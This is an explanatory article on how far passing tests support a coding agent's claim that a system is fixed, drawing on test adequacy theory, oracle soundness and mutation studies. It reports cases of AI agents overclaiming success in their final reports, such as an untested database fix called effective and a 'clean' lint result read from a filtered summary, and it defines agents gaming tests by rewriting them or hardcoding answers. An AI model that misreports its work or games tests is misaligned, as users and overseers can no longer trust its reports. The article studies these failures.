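# When coding agents call a system fixed because some of its tests pass

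## What an agent means by "fixed" and what a test run records

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit a repository (the files that make up a software project), run commands and report back, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. A developer describes a problem, and the agent works for minutes or hours before reporting that the problem is fixed, often after running some tests that passed. Those tests are evidence about the parts of the program they run, under the conditions they set up, but a user who reads "fixed" will usually take it to mean that the software now does what it should.

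### The working loop and its last message

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent runs. A surrounding program, the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a request to use a tool, such as "run this command and return the output", or a message for the user. The harness carries out any tool request, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can run for hundreds of tool calls. It ends when the model produces a message without a tool request, and the harness then shows the message and returns control to the user.

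Every turn ends with a message, and nothing in the basic loop tests whether the message is true. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for users of Claude Code, an ordinary turn ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop with three phases (gather context, act, verify) and gives the request "fix the failing tests" as an example. The agent might run the test suite, read the errors, find the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. This request is easy to check because the user asked for passing tests, and a test run shows whether they pass. When the user asks for a working login page, the agent has to choose what to run as a check, and that check may not cover everything the user asked for.

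Claude Code also saves each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, so users can check which commands ran and what they printed. Few people seem to read this file. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews held in the summer of 2025 with 17 experienced developers, who rarely watched their agents at work. Some skimmed the agent's closing summary of its changes, and participants often took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One developer, however, insisted on reading and approving every line. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and they mostly delegated small tasks, so the findings may not hold elsewhere.

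A larger survey, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), suggests that developers are more diligent, at least with the code. Of the 203 respondents, 56% said they inspect diffs (line-by-line listings of what changed) and 52% said they carefully review most or all of the generated code, but only 20% said they log or audit the agent's actions. These are self-reports, which probably overstate their diligence a little. Even if the figures are accurate, a diff doesn't show which tests ran or against what. A developer who wants to know that must open the log, rerun the tests or believe the agent's report. In the same survey, 41% said they often meet agents that claim completion while parts are missing or broken.

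Many users read the code as well as the agent's report. The report matters most when they don't, which happens a good deal. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 recorded sessions from open-source developers who opted in, and found that in 41% of sessions the agent wrote virtually all the code that the user saved to the project. The report's reader may also be another agent. When Claude Code delegates part of a task to a subagent, the main agent gets back a summary and never sees the subagent's individual tool calls.

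### What a passing test establishes

A test is a small piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output. A project's automated tests together make up its test suite. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the output is right. Usually this is an assertion, such as a line stating that the total must equal 42, though it can be a second program whose answers the developers trust. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automated oracle, a human has to determine whether the observed behaviour is correct. A weak oracle can miss errors. If the assertion requires only that a function return some number, the test will pass even when the number is wrong.

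Tests also differ in how much of the system they run. A unit test typically covers one class or module in isolation. An integration test runs two or more real components together, such as the module that takes orders and the database that stores them. An end-to-end test uses the whole system as a user would, for example by placing an order through the web page and checking that it arrives. In *Larger Testing*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, Graves uses "fidelity" to mean how closely a test reflects the system's real behaviour. Unit tests are fast and reliable but have low fidelity. Larger tests have higher fidelity, but they are slower, harder to maintain and more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the code. An agent that needs quick feedback after each edit has good reason to use unit tests, as human developers do.

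To run one component without the others, engineers often replace its dependencies with stand-ins, commonly called mocks. (Trenk and Bly, in *Test Doubles*, another chapter of the Google book, call stand-ins in general "test doubles" and use "mock" for a narrower kind.) Their example is an online shop that charges credit cards. To avoid paying transaction fees on every run, the test replaces the real card service with a few lines of code that return "success" for every charge. The test can still check that the shop rejects an expired card, since the shop's own code does this before contacting the card service. But it cannot establish whether the real service would accept the shop's requests. A poor enough stand-in makes a test nearly worthless, such as a hypothetical database stand-in Trenk and Bly describe, which ignores all the data it receives and always returns empty results.

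Unit tests cannot catch some faults, even when every stand-in is accurate. Graves mentions configuration, the settings a deployed program starts up with, and adds that configuration changes are the leading cause of Google's major outages. A bad setting can bring down a service even when its code is correct.

A passing run therefore records only that this version of the code, on these inputs and with these stand-ins, gave results that these oracles accepted. Testing theorists have proposed formal rules, known as adequacy criteria, for how many such results would be enough.

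### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Benchmarks for coding agents rely on the same kind of evidence. SWE-bench, for years the most prominent, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task is based on a real issue (a bug report or request) that the project's developers resolved in a pull request (a proposed set of changes). The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own set of changes, called a patch.

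*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes how SWE-bench scores an agent's patch. The benchmark's software applies the patch together with the developers' changes to the test files, then runs the tests in those files. The task counts as solved if at least one test that failed before now passes, a sign that the issue is gone, and any tests that passed before still pass, a sign that the patch broke nothing. The software doesn't run test files that the original pull request left unchanged, so a patch can break something they cover and still count as solved.

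Researchers in automated program repair call a patch that passes the tests "plausible" rather than "correct", because it may still be wrong. Wang and colleagues give an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point in the plane raised an error about imaginary coordinates, although there were none. The cause was a function for extracting the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, it always returned something that Python treats as true, so every coordinate was treated as imaginary. The reference patch, written by SymPy's developers, explicitly checks whether the imaginary part is zero. The patch from an agent called CodeStory skips the whole safety check whenever evaluation is off. This removes the error in the bug report and passes the benchmark's tests, but it also lets SymPy accept a point with a coordinate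 that really is imaginary, which it should reject.

OpenAI had 93 developers screen the tasks for faulty ones and produced a 500-task subset, SWE-bench Verified, which includes the SymPy example. OpenAI has since stopped evaluating models on that subset. It explained why in a February 2026 post cited by *SWE-Together* (2026), a newer benchmark built from recorded user sessions.

The agent's report does not affect this score. If two agents submit the same patch, one that writes "all fixed" gets the same mark as one that writes "I was unable to confirm this."

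### A database that stayed empty

The report matters much more in a real session. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case from the SWE-chat collection in which a user's server was producing errors about missing tables. A database keeps its records in tables, and a program has to create them before another can query them. The SQL statements that create the tables make up the schema. The agent added calls to a routine that initializes the schema, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before two components, the checkpoint and shadow indexers, try to query them.

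The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after the user challenged it, and found that the routine discarded every chunk of SQL because each chunk began with a comment (a note for human readers, which the database ignores). The routine was presumably meant to skip comments, but it also skipped the statements that followed them, so the new calls ran a routine that created no tables.

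An agent that says "fixed" may be reporting any of four facts: it made the edit, a check ran, the check passed, or the system works. In this session the agent did make the edit, and the diff showed sensible-looking calls in sensible places. In the sequence that Yang and colleagues give, the first check of the outcome was the user's restart, which failed.

Suppose the agent had tested its work before reporting. A unit test with a mock database could have checked that the server now calls the initialization routine when it starts, and it would have passed because the calls were there. A test that gave the routine one SQL statement without a leading comment might well have passed too. To catch the fault, a test had to run the routine with the project's actual schema on a real, empty database and then check for the tables. Restarting the server and looking for the errors was an easier way to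 catch it. The agent could have cited several passing tests, all of them genuine, and the user would still have seen the missing-table errors.

In another session from the same study, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, but filtered the output down to a summary line showing that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same summary line can appear alongside error messages, so the agent had no grounds for saying that the check had passed. In a different session, an agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode, tested its initialization with a mock client in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it "should start normally". That test did pass, but it had not used OpenCode's actual services, and the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

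### Wrong fixes, wrong reports and gamed tests

Three things go wrong in such cases, and people often confuse them. One is that the fix can be incorrect, which depends on what the code does. The SymPy patch is incorrect regardless of what CodeStory wrote about it.

Checking whether an agent's report is accurate means comparing its statements with the record of its work. An overclaim is a statement that goes beyond that record or contradicts it, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. Yang and colleagues, who found at least one overclaim in 162 of 435 sampled reports, treat the accuracy of the report as separate from the success of the task. An agent can therefore report accurately on an unfinished task. The database agent could have written that it had added the calls but had not yet checked whether the tables existed. The server would still have been broken, but the user would have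 known what to check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of failed run. In an "honest failure", the agent acknowledges that it could not complete the task, and in a "false success", it claims an outcome that never happened, such as a refund that does not appear in the database.

An agent can also do the work correctly but report it inaccurately. In one of Yang and colleagues' sessions, an agent had to add items to a project's to-do list. It correctly created and committed four new files, but reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14 instead of 10. An overclaim goes beyond the evidence but can still turn out to be true, so Yang and colleagues note that a gap in support does not by itself make a claim false. They also don't mark a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent ran no test.

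An agent games a test when it aims for a passing result rather than the behaviour the test is meant to check, for instance by rewriting the test or making the program return the expected answer for the one input the test uses. Advani's paper describes a related idea, "corrupt success", which is Cao and colleagues' term for runs that earn a passing score although the agent broke the rules along the way, say by skipping a required policy check. This category is wider than gaming because it includes wrong procedures that reach the right result by coincidence. It cannot overlap with false success as Advani defines it, because false success requires a failing score.

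A patch alone often doesn't show whether an agent gamed a test. Wang and colleagues read the SymPy patch as a failure to locate the bug, which seems the natural reading, but an agent that understood the bug and was only trying to make the error message go away could have written the same lines. Telling the two cases apart would require a record of how the agent arrived at the patch.

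## Test adequacy theory and why tested parts do not make a tested whole

Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. A few years later, Goodenough and Gerhart looked for a rule for choosing tests so thorough that any program that passed them had to be correct. Zhu, Hall and May describe the two properties such a rule would need in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997). It must be reliable, meaning that a program passes either all the test sets that satisfy the rule or none of them. It must also be valid, meaning that for every error in a program, some test set that satisfies the rule can reveal it. If a program passes one such set, it passes them all because the rule is reliable, and it therefore has no errors because the rule is valid. But no computable rule has both properties, as Howden pointed out in 1976. Researchers turned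 to rules that only approximate the ideal.

### Rules for when to stop testing

An adequacy criterion is a function that takes a program, a specification and a set of tests, and returns true if the tests are thorough enough for that program and specification. Some criteria instead return a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of the program's statements that the tests run. In both cases, the result doesn't depend on whether the program passed the tests, so someone still has to check the outputs.

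The best-known criteria concern coverage. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Branch coverage requires them to produce every outcome of each decision. Suppose a program contains the line "if the customer has a coupon, subtract 10" and no code for customers without one. A single test with a coupon runs every statement, but branch coverage also requires a test without a coupon. Path coverage is stricter, since the tests must follow every possible route from the program's start to its end, and a program with a loop can have infinitely many routes.

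Elaine Weyuker, in a 1984 report and a 1986 paper, asked what properties any sensible criterion based on a program's code should have. She proposed a list of axioms, several of which look too obvious to write down:

- Applicability: every program has some adequate test set.
- Non-exhaustive applicability: for at least one program, a test set that omits some possible inputs is adequate.
- Monotonicity: if T is adequate for P, then T with extra tests added is also adequate for P.
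- Inadequate empty set: running no tests is never adequate.

Even the applicability and monotonicity axioms rule out some criteria. Frankl and Weyuker (1988) note in *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria* that most path-based criteria fail applicability, because some programs contain paths that no input can trigger. A family of criteria that Weyuker had helped design failed for this reason, so she and Frankl redefined it. Monotonicity excludes a rule that Memon mentions in lecture slides on the axioms, which is to stop when testing finds fewer than 50 errors per 1,000 hours. A tester who kept testing after meeting that target might find a cluster of errors, and the extra tests would make adequate testing inadequate.

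### Why adequacy leaves out correctness

Weyuker gave a short proof that monotonicity conflicts with the condition that a test set is adequate only if the program passes it. Mutation adequacy, which judges tests by whether they detect small faults planted in the program, originally had this condition.

Suppose an adequacy criterion is monotonic and requires correct output on every test. Let T be an adequate test set for a program P, and suppose P gives a wrong answer on some input x. By monotonicity, T is still adequate after x is added, so P must give the right answer on x, a contradiction. Any program with an adequate test set is therefore correct on every input. If the criterion also satisfies applicability, meaning that every program has an adequate test set, then every program is correct, which is absurd.

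One of the three conditions must be dropped. Weyuker dropped correctness, arguing that it has no bearing on whether a program has been tested enough. Parrish and Zweben later tried keeping it by applying monotonicity only to test sets on which the program is correct. That is consistent, but it makes adequacy provisional, because adding another test might make an adequate test set inadequate.

Weyuker separates whether a test set is adequate from whether the program passes it, and holds that a program may be incorrect even if it passes an adequate test set. Zhu and colleagues note that under every criterion they discuss, a program can pass an adequate test set and then fail on the next input. A coding agent can therefore accurately report full branch coverage and no failing tests for a program that crashes when its user opens it.

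### Two tests, four paths

Two of Weyuker's less obvious axioms concern parts and wholes. One of them, antidecomposition, is that a test set can be adequate for a program even though the values that reach one of its components during those tests are not an adequate test set for that component. Memon gives the example of a program that reads two numbers and passes them to a general sorting routine. Tests can exercise this program thoroughly without giving the routine a list of three numbers.

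The axiom matters whenever someone reuses code in a new place. Perry and Kaiser (1988), in *Adequate Testing and Object-Oriented Programming*, applied it to inheritance, which builds a new component by extending an old one. In their example, a window manager has a well-tested method that initializes the screen to blank. A programmer extends the window manager with a new method that puts a picture in the background. If the old method runs after the new one, it may erase the picture, even though its code hasn't changed. Perry and Kaiser concluded that inherited code needs retesting in most contexts, contrary to what programmers commonly assumed at the time.

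Anticomposition means that tests adequate for each part of a program may not be adequate for the whole. For some programs P and Q and some test set T, T is adequate for P, and the values that reach Q when P runs on T are adequate for Q, but T is not adequate for P;Q, the program that runs P and then Q.

A small online shop with two components shows how this happens. The first component sets an order's parcel count to 0 if the order is a gift card, which goes by e-mail, and to 1 otherwise. The second displays the total shipping cost, or divides it by the number of parcels if the customer has asked for the cost per parcel. Each component has one two-way branch and therefore two paths, so the shop as a whole has four. Two tests can cover both paths of each component.

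| Order | Display | Tested? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift card | Total | Yes | Shows 0 |
| Book | Per parcel | Yes | Shows 4 |
| Book | Total | No | Shows 4 |
| Gift card | Per parcel | No | Divides by zero and crashes |

Both tests pass. Together they cover every path of the first component, and the values it passes to the second component cover every path there, so each component is adequately tested under path coverage. But the tests ran only two of the whole system's four paths, so the system is not adequately tested, and one of the paths they missed crashes.

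Branch coverage does not reveal the gap. Every branch in the combined program belongs to one component or the other, and the two tests took all of them, so a coverage tool would show 100%. According to Memon, anticomposition is meant to eliminate criteria that do not provide for testing how pieces of a program interact. Branch coverage does not provide for this when components run in sequence.

Ten such components in a row have 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, paths. Two tests can still cover every branch, if the second goes the opposite way from the first at every decision, but they cover only 2 of the 1,024 paths. By Perry and Kaiser's general count, if P has p paths and Q has q, the sequence can have up to p × q paths, while a test set with one test per path of P covers at most p of them. They consider sequences the simpler case. If P calls Q repeatedly, or each calls the other, each can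 change the conditions under which the other runs in ways that stand-ins in a unit test would not reproduce. They conclude that integration testing is always necessary in addition to unit testing, whatever the programming language.

Covering all 1,024 paths is seldom practical, but catching the crash doesn't require it. The crash occurs whenever two of the ten decisions go a particular way, so it lies on 256 of the paths. Ten tests that each followed a path chosen uniformly at random would miss it only about 6% of the time. If a fault needed all ten decisions to go a particular way, it would lie on a single path, and ten such tests would miss it 99% of the time. How much the untested combinations matter therefore depends on how many conditions must coincide to trigger a fault, not only on the number of paths.

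### Tests on inputs that the system never sends

A simpler problem is that a component's tests may use only inputs that the system never sends it. Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, divides the possible inputs of a component M into those that the program containing M actually sends and those it never sends. A test set drawn entirely from the second group can still satisfy a criterion such as statement coverage, which makes it adequate for M in the traditional sense but not for M as the program uses it. In the database session that Yang and colleagues describe, a test using SQL without a leading comment would have had this flaw, because every chunk of the project's schema began with a comment.

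Rosenblum proposes two definitions to close this gap. Unit tests of M are adequate for a given program if they satisfy the criterion on the inputs that the program sends to M. Integration tests are adequate if runs of the whole program exercise M over the same range of inputs. Both definitions require knowing how the program uses M. An agent with the whole repository open can probably find this out when the inputs come from files in the project, but it may have to guess when they come from users or outside services.

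### What critics made of the axioms

Rosenblum accepts that the composition axioms are true but doubts that they are much use in practice. They concern programs that run in sequence, whereas modern components call one another. They treat adequacy as all or nothing, but testers rarely satisfy any criterion completely. Each axiom is also only a claim that a bad case exists, so it describes the worst case rather than the usual one.

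In 1989, Zweben and Gourlay, and separately Hamlet, questioned whether the axiomatic approach could provide useful comparisons, because the axioms fail to distinguish most adequacy criteria from one another. Memon's slides include a deliberately silly criterion that satisfies all eight of the 1986 axioms, which shows how weak that early list was. The criterion assigns every program a unique number from which its text can be recovered, and counts a test set as adequate if it contains that number as an input. Every program then has an adequate test set of size one, chosen without regard to what the program does.

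Weyuker had conceded much of this the year before. By Perry and Kaiser's account, her 1988 paper expanded the list to eleven axioms and showed that they still admit criteria with no bearing on finding errors. One new axiom says that renaming a program's variables must not change which tests are adequate. This excludes the silly criterion, but a version that standardizes variable names before numbering the programs still satisfies the axiom. Failing an axiom therefore exposes a weakness in a criterion, but satisfying all eleven does little to show that the criterion helps find errors.

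The inference from tested parts to a tested whole is still invalid. One counterexample is enough to show this, and the shop is one. But the critics are right that a developer can't work out from the axioms how often the inference fails. Coverage figures may not help much either. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation testing were all weak predictors of whether tests written by language models would find faults in code written by language models.

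### How many passes support what failure rate

There is a way to get a number from passing tests, but it needs a particular kind of test. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the requests it receives in real use, and a tester draws n requests independently from that same use. The probability that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a long run of passes unlikely, so the run puts a ceiling on p. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

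p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n straight passes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is the rate above which n straight passes would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is about 26% after 10 passes, about 5% after 59, and about 1% after 299. For larger n, it is approximately 3/n.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a utility company that wanted to show that the software for shutting down a nuclear reactor in an emergency would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. For 99% confidence, the software had to handle 4,603 demands in a row without a failure. All parties agreed that the company's simulator could produce demands representative of real operation and that they could judge each response correctly.

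Littlewood and Wright's main question was what to do if the software failed partway through the test and the engineers fixed the fault. Restarting the same test ignores the evidence from the failure. On their calculation, which starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must get through another 5,635 demands without failing. If it fails on the first demand, that number rises to 6,634. The calculation doesn't allow for the chance that a repair introduces a new fault, so the true requirement could be higher. They also point out that software put through the same test repeatedly will eventually pass, whatever its real failure rate and even if nobody fixes anything.

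A coding agent that keeps editing until its tests pass is uncomfortably close to following that last procedure. Its edits usually remove faults, so this is much better than rerunning the same broken program. But the final run uses tests that the agent has already been working to satisfy, and the earlier failures tend not to be counted.

The larger difficulty is how the agent chooses its tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that, under the standard method, each test case must be as likely to be generated as it is to occur in real operation. An agent instead chooses its tests after reading the bug report and the code. It will probably try the input from the report and a few variations, which the code it has just written probably handles. If the agent has misunderstood what the user wants, the same misunderstanding can shape both the code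 and the expected outputs, and then twenty passing tests are little better than one. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), which proposes checking AI-written code end to end against the real state of a system, similarly argues against trusting unit tests from the agent that wrote the code, because the agent could pass its own tests trivially.

Hand-picked tests can still be better than random ones at finding faults. A tester who wonders about orders with no parcels will try one at once, while a random sample might need thousands of real orders to include that case. But the formula doesn't convert passes on hand-picked tests into a failure rate, so an agent with 59 passing unit tests has not shown that the program works 95% of the time.

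Statisticians have loosened some of the assumptions. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, give formulas that combine test results with prior assumptions about the software. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) has a theorem that bounds the failure rate when the tests may not be independent, but the theorem is still meant for large numbers of randomly generated demands.

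Tests of the parts can sometimes support a claim about the whole. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) builds on a method that derives a cautious reliability bound for a whole system from independent statistical tests of each component. The method also needs a structure function, which specifies which combinations of component failures bring the system down. For the shop, the second component's test inputs would have to include zero parcels as often as real orders do. An ordinary unit test suite doesn't sample inputs this way and doesn't include a structure function.

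### What the oracle checks

The discussion so far has assumed that a pass means the program behaved correctly on that test. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, argue that testing theory had largely made the same assumption, and they add the oracle, the check that determines whether a test passes, to the formal theory. An oracle is complete if it passes every test on which the program behaves correctly, so it never raises a false alarm. It is sound if it passes only those tests, so it never misses an error, and a perfect oracle is both complete and sound. Most oracles are designed to be complete, but few are sound, because they typically check only part of what the program produces.

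In one of their examples, a program is supposed to output, at each step, the number it received at the step before. It stores each input in a temporary variable until the next step, but mistakenly doubles the number when storing it. There are 100 possible inputs, from −49 to 50. One test plan runs all 100 possible one-step tests. Another runs a single two-step test, chosen at random.

If the oracle checks only the output, the 100 short tests never find the fault, because the doubled number doesn't come out until the second step. The single longer test finds it 99% of the time, missing it only when the first input is 0. If the oracle also checks the temporary variable, the 100 short tests always find the fault, and the longer test finds it 99.99% of the time. The better plan depends on the oracle, so calling one set of tests more thorough than another means little without specifying what the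 tests check.

An unsound oracle also weakens the bound on the failure rate. After 59 independent passes, the 5% ceiling applies only to failures the oracle would detect. If it detects only half of all failures, the ceiling on the true rate is about 10%. The agent in the Biome session relied on an unsound oracle when it took a summary line as proof of a clean check.

Tests that agents write often run code without fully checking what it does. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) compared agents' tests with those of the projects' own developers, using small faults planted in the code. On average, a passing test from one of the Codex-based configurations caught 91% of the faults that the developers' test caught. But among passing tests that ran almost exactly the same code as the developers' test, between 17.4% and 69.7%, depending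 on the project, missed at least one fault that the developers' test detected. Most of the tests that missed faults ran the faulty code but checked less of its behavior than the developers' tests did.

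## Mutation and coverage studies of how much a passing suite would notice

Since the 1970s, researchers have planted small faults in programs to see whether the tests fail, a practice known as mutation testing. It measures how wrong a program could be before a test failed, which a passing run alone doesn't show.

### How mutation testing works

A mutation tool starts from a program that passes all its tests. It applies mutation operators, which are rules for making one small change, such as swapping + for −, replacing > with >=, negating a condition, altering a constant or deleting a statement. Each change produces a faulty copy of the program, called a mutant, and the tool runs the test suite on every mutant. A mutant is "killed" if any test fails and "survives" if they all pass. If a mutant survives, the suite would have missed the same fault if a programmer had made it.

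Some mutants behave exactly like the original. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, give the example of a loop that counts up by ones and stops when the count equals 10. If a mutant stops when the count is at least 10, nothing changes. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, so the score leaves it out:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

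No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, and checking the surviving mutants by hand is slow. Some studies therefore treat every mutant that no available test kills as equivalent, while others leave equivalent mutants in the total. This makes scores from different studies hard to compare.

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward set out the two assumptions behind mutation testing in 1978. The first is that competent programmers write code that is nearly right, so their faults tend to be small. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests that catch small faults will also catch most of the larger ones.

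### A free-shipping rule

Suppose an online shop charges 5 for shipping but ships orders of 50 or more for free. A function sets the fee to 5, changes it to 0 if the order total is at least 50, adds the fee to the total if the fee is more than 0, and returns the result. One test checks that an order of 80 costs 80, and the only other test checks that an order of 20 costs 25. Both pass, and together they run every line and take every branch.

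| Mutation | Effect | With two tests | With a third test: an order of 50 must cost 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least 50" becomes "more than 50" | An order of 50 costs 55 | Survives | Killed |
| "At least 50" becomes "less than 50" | An order of 80 costs 85 | Killed | Killed |
| The fee of 5 becomes 6 | An order of 20 costs 26 | Killed | Killed |
| "Add the fee" becomes "subtract the fee" | An order of 20 costs 15 | Killed | Killed |
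| "Fee more than 0" becomes "fee at least 0" | None, because adding 0 changes nothing | Equivalent | Equivalent |

The two tests kill three of the four mutants that count, for a mutation score of 75%. The third test raises the score to 100%, but coverage was already 100% without it. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a paper from Meta, makes the same point about accepting new tests, which can reveal a fault without covering any new line.

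The perfect score depends on which mutants the tool made. If it had also changed 50 to 49, the new mutant would ship an order of 49 free, but all three tests would still pass and the score would drop to 80%.

### Coverage and suite size

Inozemtseva and Holmes wanted to know whether coverage predicts how many mutants a suite kills. They drew 31,000 random subsets of fixed sizes (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on) from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. For each subset, they measured coverage and the share of mutants killed.

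Across subsets of all sizes, those with higher coverage usually killed more mutants. But a bigger suite tends to do better on both measures because it has more tests. Among subsets of the same size, the correlation was low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, where 1 would mean that coverage ranked the subsets perfectly. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, one measure fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted mutant kills little better than statement coverage did.

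In HSQLDB, a database program, by contrast, subsets of the tests with higher coverage killed a smaller share of the mutants in the lines they ran, because they included tests that ran a lot of code without catching many faults in it. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage can help find under-tested code, but that a high figure doesn't show a suite is effective.

Their study measured effectiveness with mutants, so its conclusion about real faults is only as good as the resemblance between the two.

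### Whether mutants resemble real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked whether mutants resemble real faults, using 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' suite with and without the test that exposed it. If mutants are good substitutes, adding that test should also kill at least one mutant that the suite had missed. It did for 73% of the faults, but when the added test ran no new lines, it killed only two more mutants on average.

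The researchers then examined the other 27% of faults by hand. Better mutation operators could have covered about a third of these, but for 17% of all the faults they found no operator that would help. Most of that 17% were wrong algorithms, which the developers had fixed by rewriting or modifying them. This fits poorly with the assumption that programmers' mistakes are small. In another case, the code read a value directly instead of calling an existing method that first checks whether the value is missing. The tests already killed every mutant in that method, so the test that exposed the fault killed no new ones.

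Just and colleagues also generated about 35,000 test suites automatically. Mutation score correlated with the detection of real faults in all five programs, and in four of them the correlation was significantly stronger than for statement coverage.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected that Just and colleagues had not controlled for suite size, and drew random suites from large pools of tests for 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults in C programs. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite sizes varied, but fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when size was fixed. One reason is that few mutants are related to a given fault. Most faults had at least one mutant that behaved very much like them, but only about 1% of all mutants were even moderately similar.

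Even so, the suites with the highest scores did find more faults. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% of suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. Among faults where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were on average 11 percentage points more likely to detect the fault in the Java programs and 46 points more likely in the C programs. The top suites were not significantly better for 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults.

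### The dispute over suite size

The two studies of real faults seem to contradict each other. The coverage study has a similar conflict with another 2014 study, in which Gopinath and colleagues found that coverage strongly predicted mutant detection across 250 Java projects and that suite size added nothing to the prediction. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) tried to settle both disputes in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. The team included researchers from three of the four studies, but none from Papadakis's.

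They argue that fixing suite size is the wrong control. Developers don't set out to write exactly 30 tests, and they don't pick tests at random. There is also a statistical problem. A suite either detects a given fault or it doesn't, and a yes-or-no outcome cannot correlate perfectly with a continuous score. If a share p of suites detect the fault and their mutation scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

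r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The ceiling is about 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 when 90% or only 10% do.

In the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detect one particular fault. A random suite containing a tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of those 23, which caps the correlation at 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.31 looks less weak when compared with that cap than with the usual maximum of 1.

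In their own comparison, Chen and colleagues built test suites one test at a time. While coverage could still rise, choosing tests that raised it found faults at least as well as choosing tests that killed more mutants, and both did better than choosing at random. Once coverage reached its maximum, choosing tests that killed more mutants still found more faults. Overall, it worked best to raise coverage first and then kill more mutants.

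The statistical objection explains why the fixed-size correlations are low. A suite that kills more mutants will usually find more real faults, but developers still can't use these studies to convert a mutation score of 80% into the chance that the suite would catch the next bug.

### Scores of tests written by models and agents

For *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the developers' tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had Claude Code, Codex and Cursor write new ones. They planted up to 120 mutants in each project. Each agent's suites killed more mutants on average than the developers' suites, but the lead was smaller on larger projects. On those with 5,000 to 10,000 lines, which is still small by industrial standards, Codex roughly matched the developers and only Claude Code was still far ahead.

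Much of the agents' advantage came from writing more tests. Claude Code typically wrote over seven times as many as the developers, and its tests covered 2.2 lines each on average, compared with 8.5 for the developers' tests and 11.6 for Codex's. The researchers also replaced the body of every function with a stub that did nothing useful. Some tests still passed, which showed that they had not been checking the function's behaviour. Claude Code's suites had the highest share of these tests on average.

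Records of 675 Codex runs show how weak tests came about. In 56% of the runs, the researchers found no attempt to measure coverage, so the agent had no measure of which code its passing tests missed. In 11%, the final suite contained a faulty oracle, the part of a test that decides whether a result is correct. Some of these tests required behaviour that the agent had itself identified as wrong.

Suites for single classes score higher. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports average mutation scores of about 92% to 95% for most models, counting only classes where the suites ran. Excluding the others can raise scores a good deal. *XREPOTEST* (2026), which tested 14 models on Go, Rust and Ruby code, found higher scores for every model and language when it counted only tests that ran successfully.

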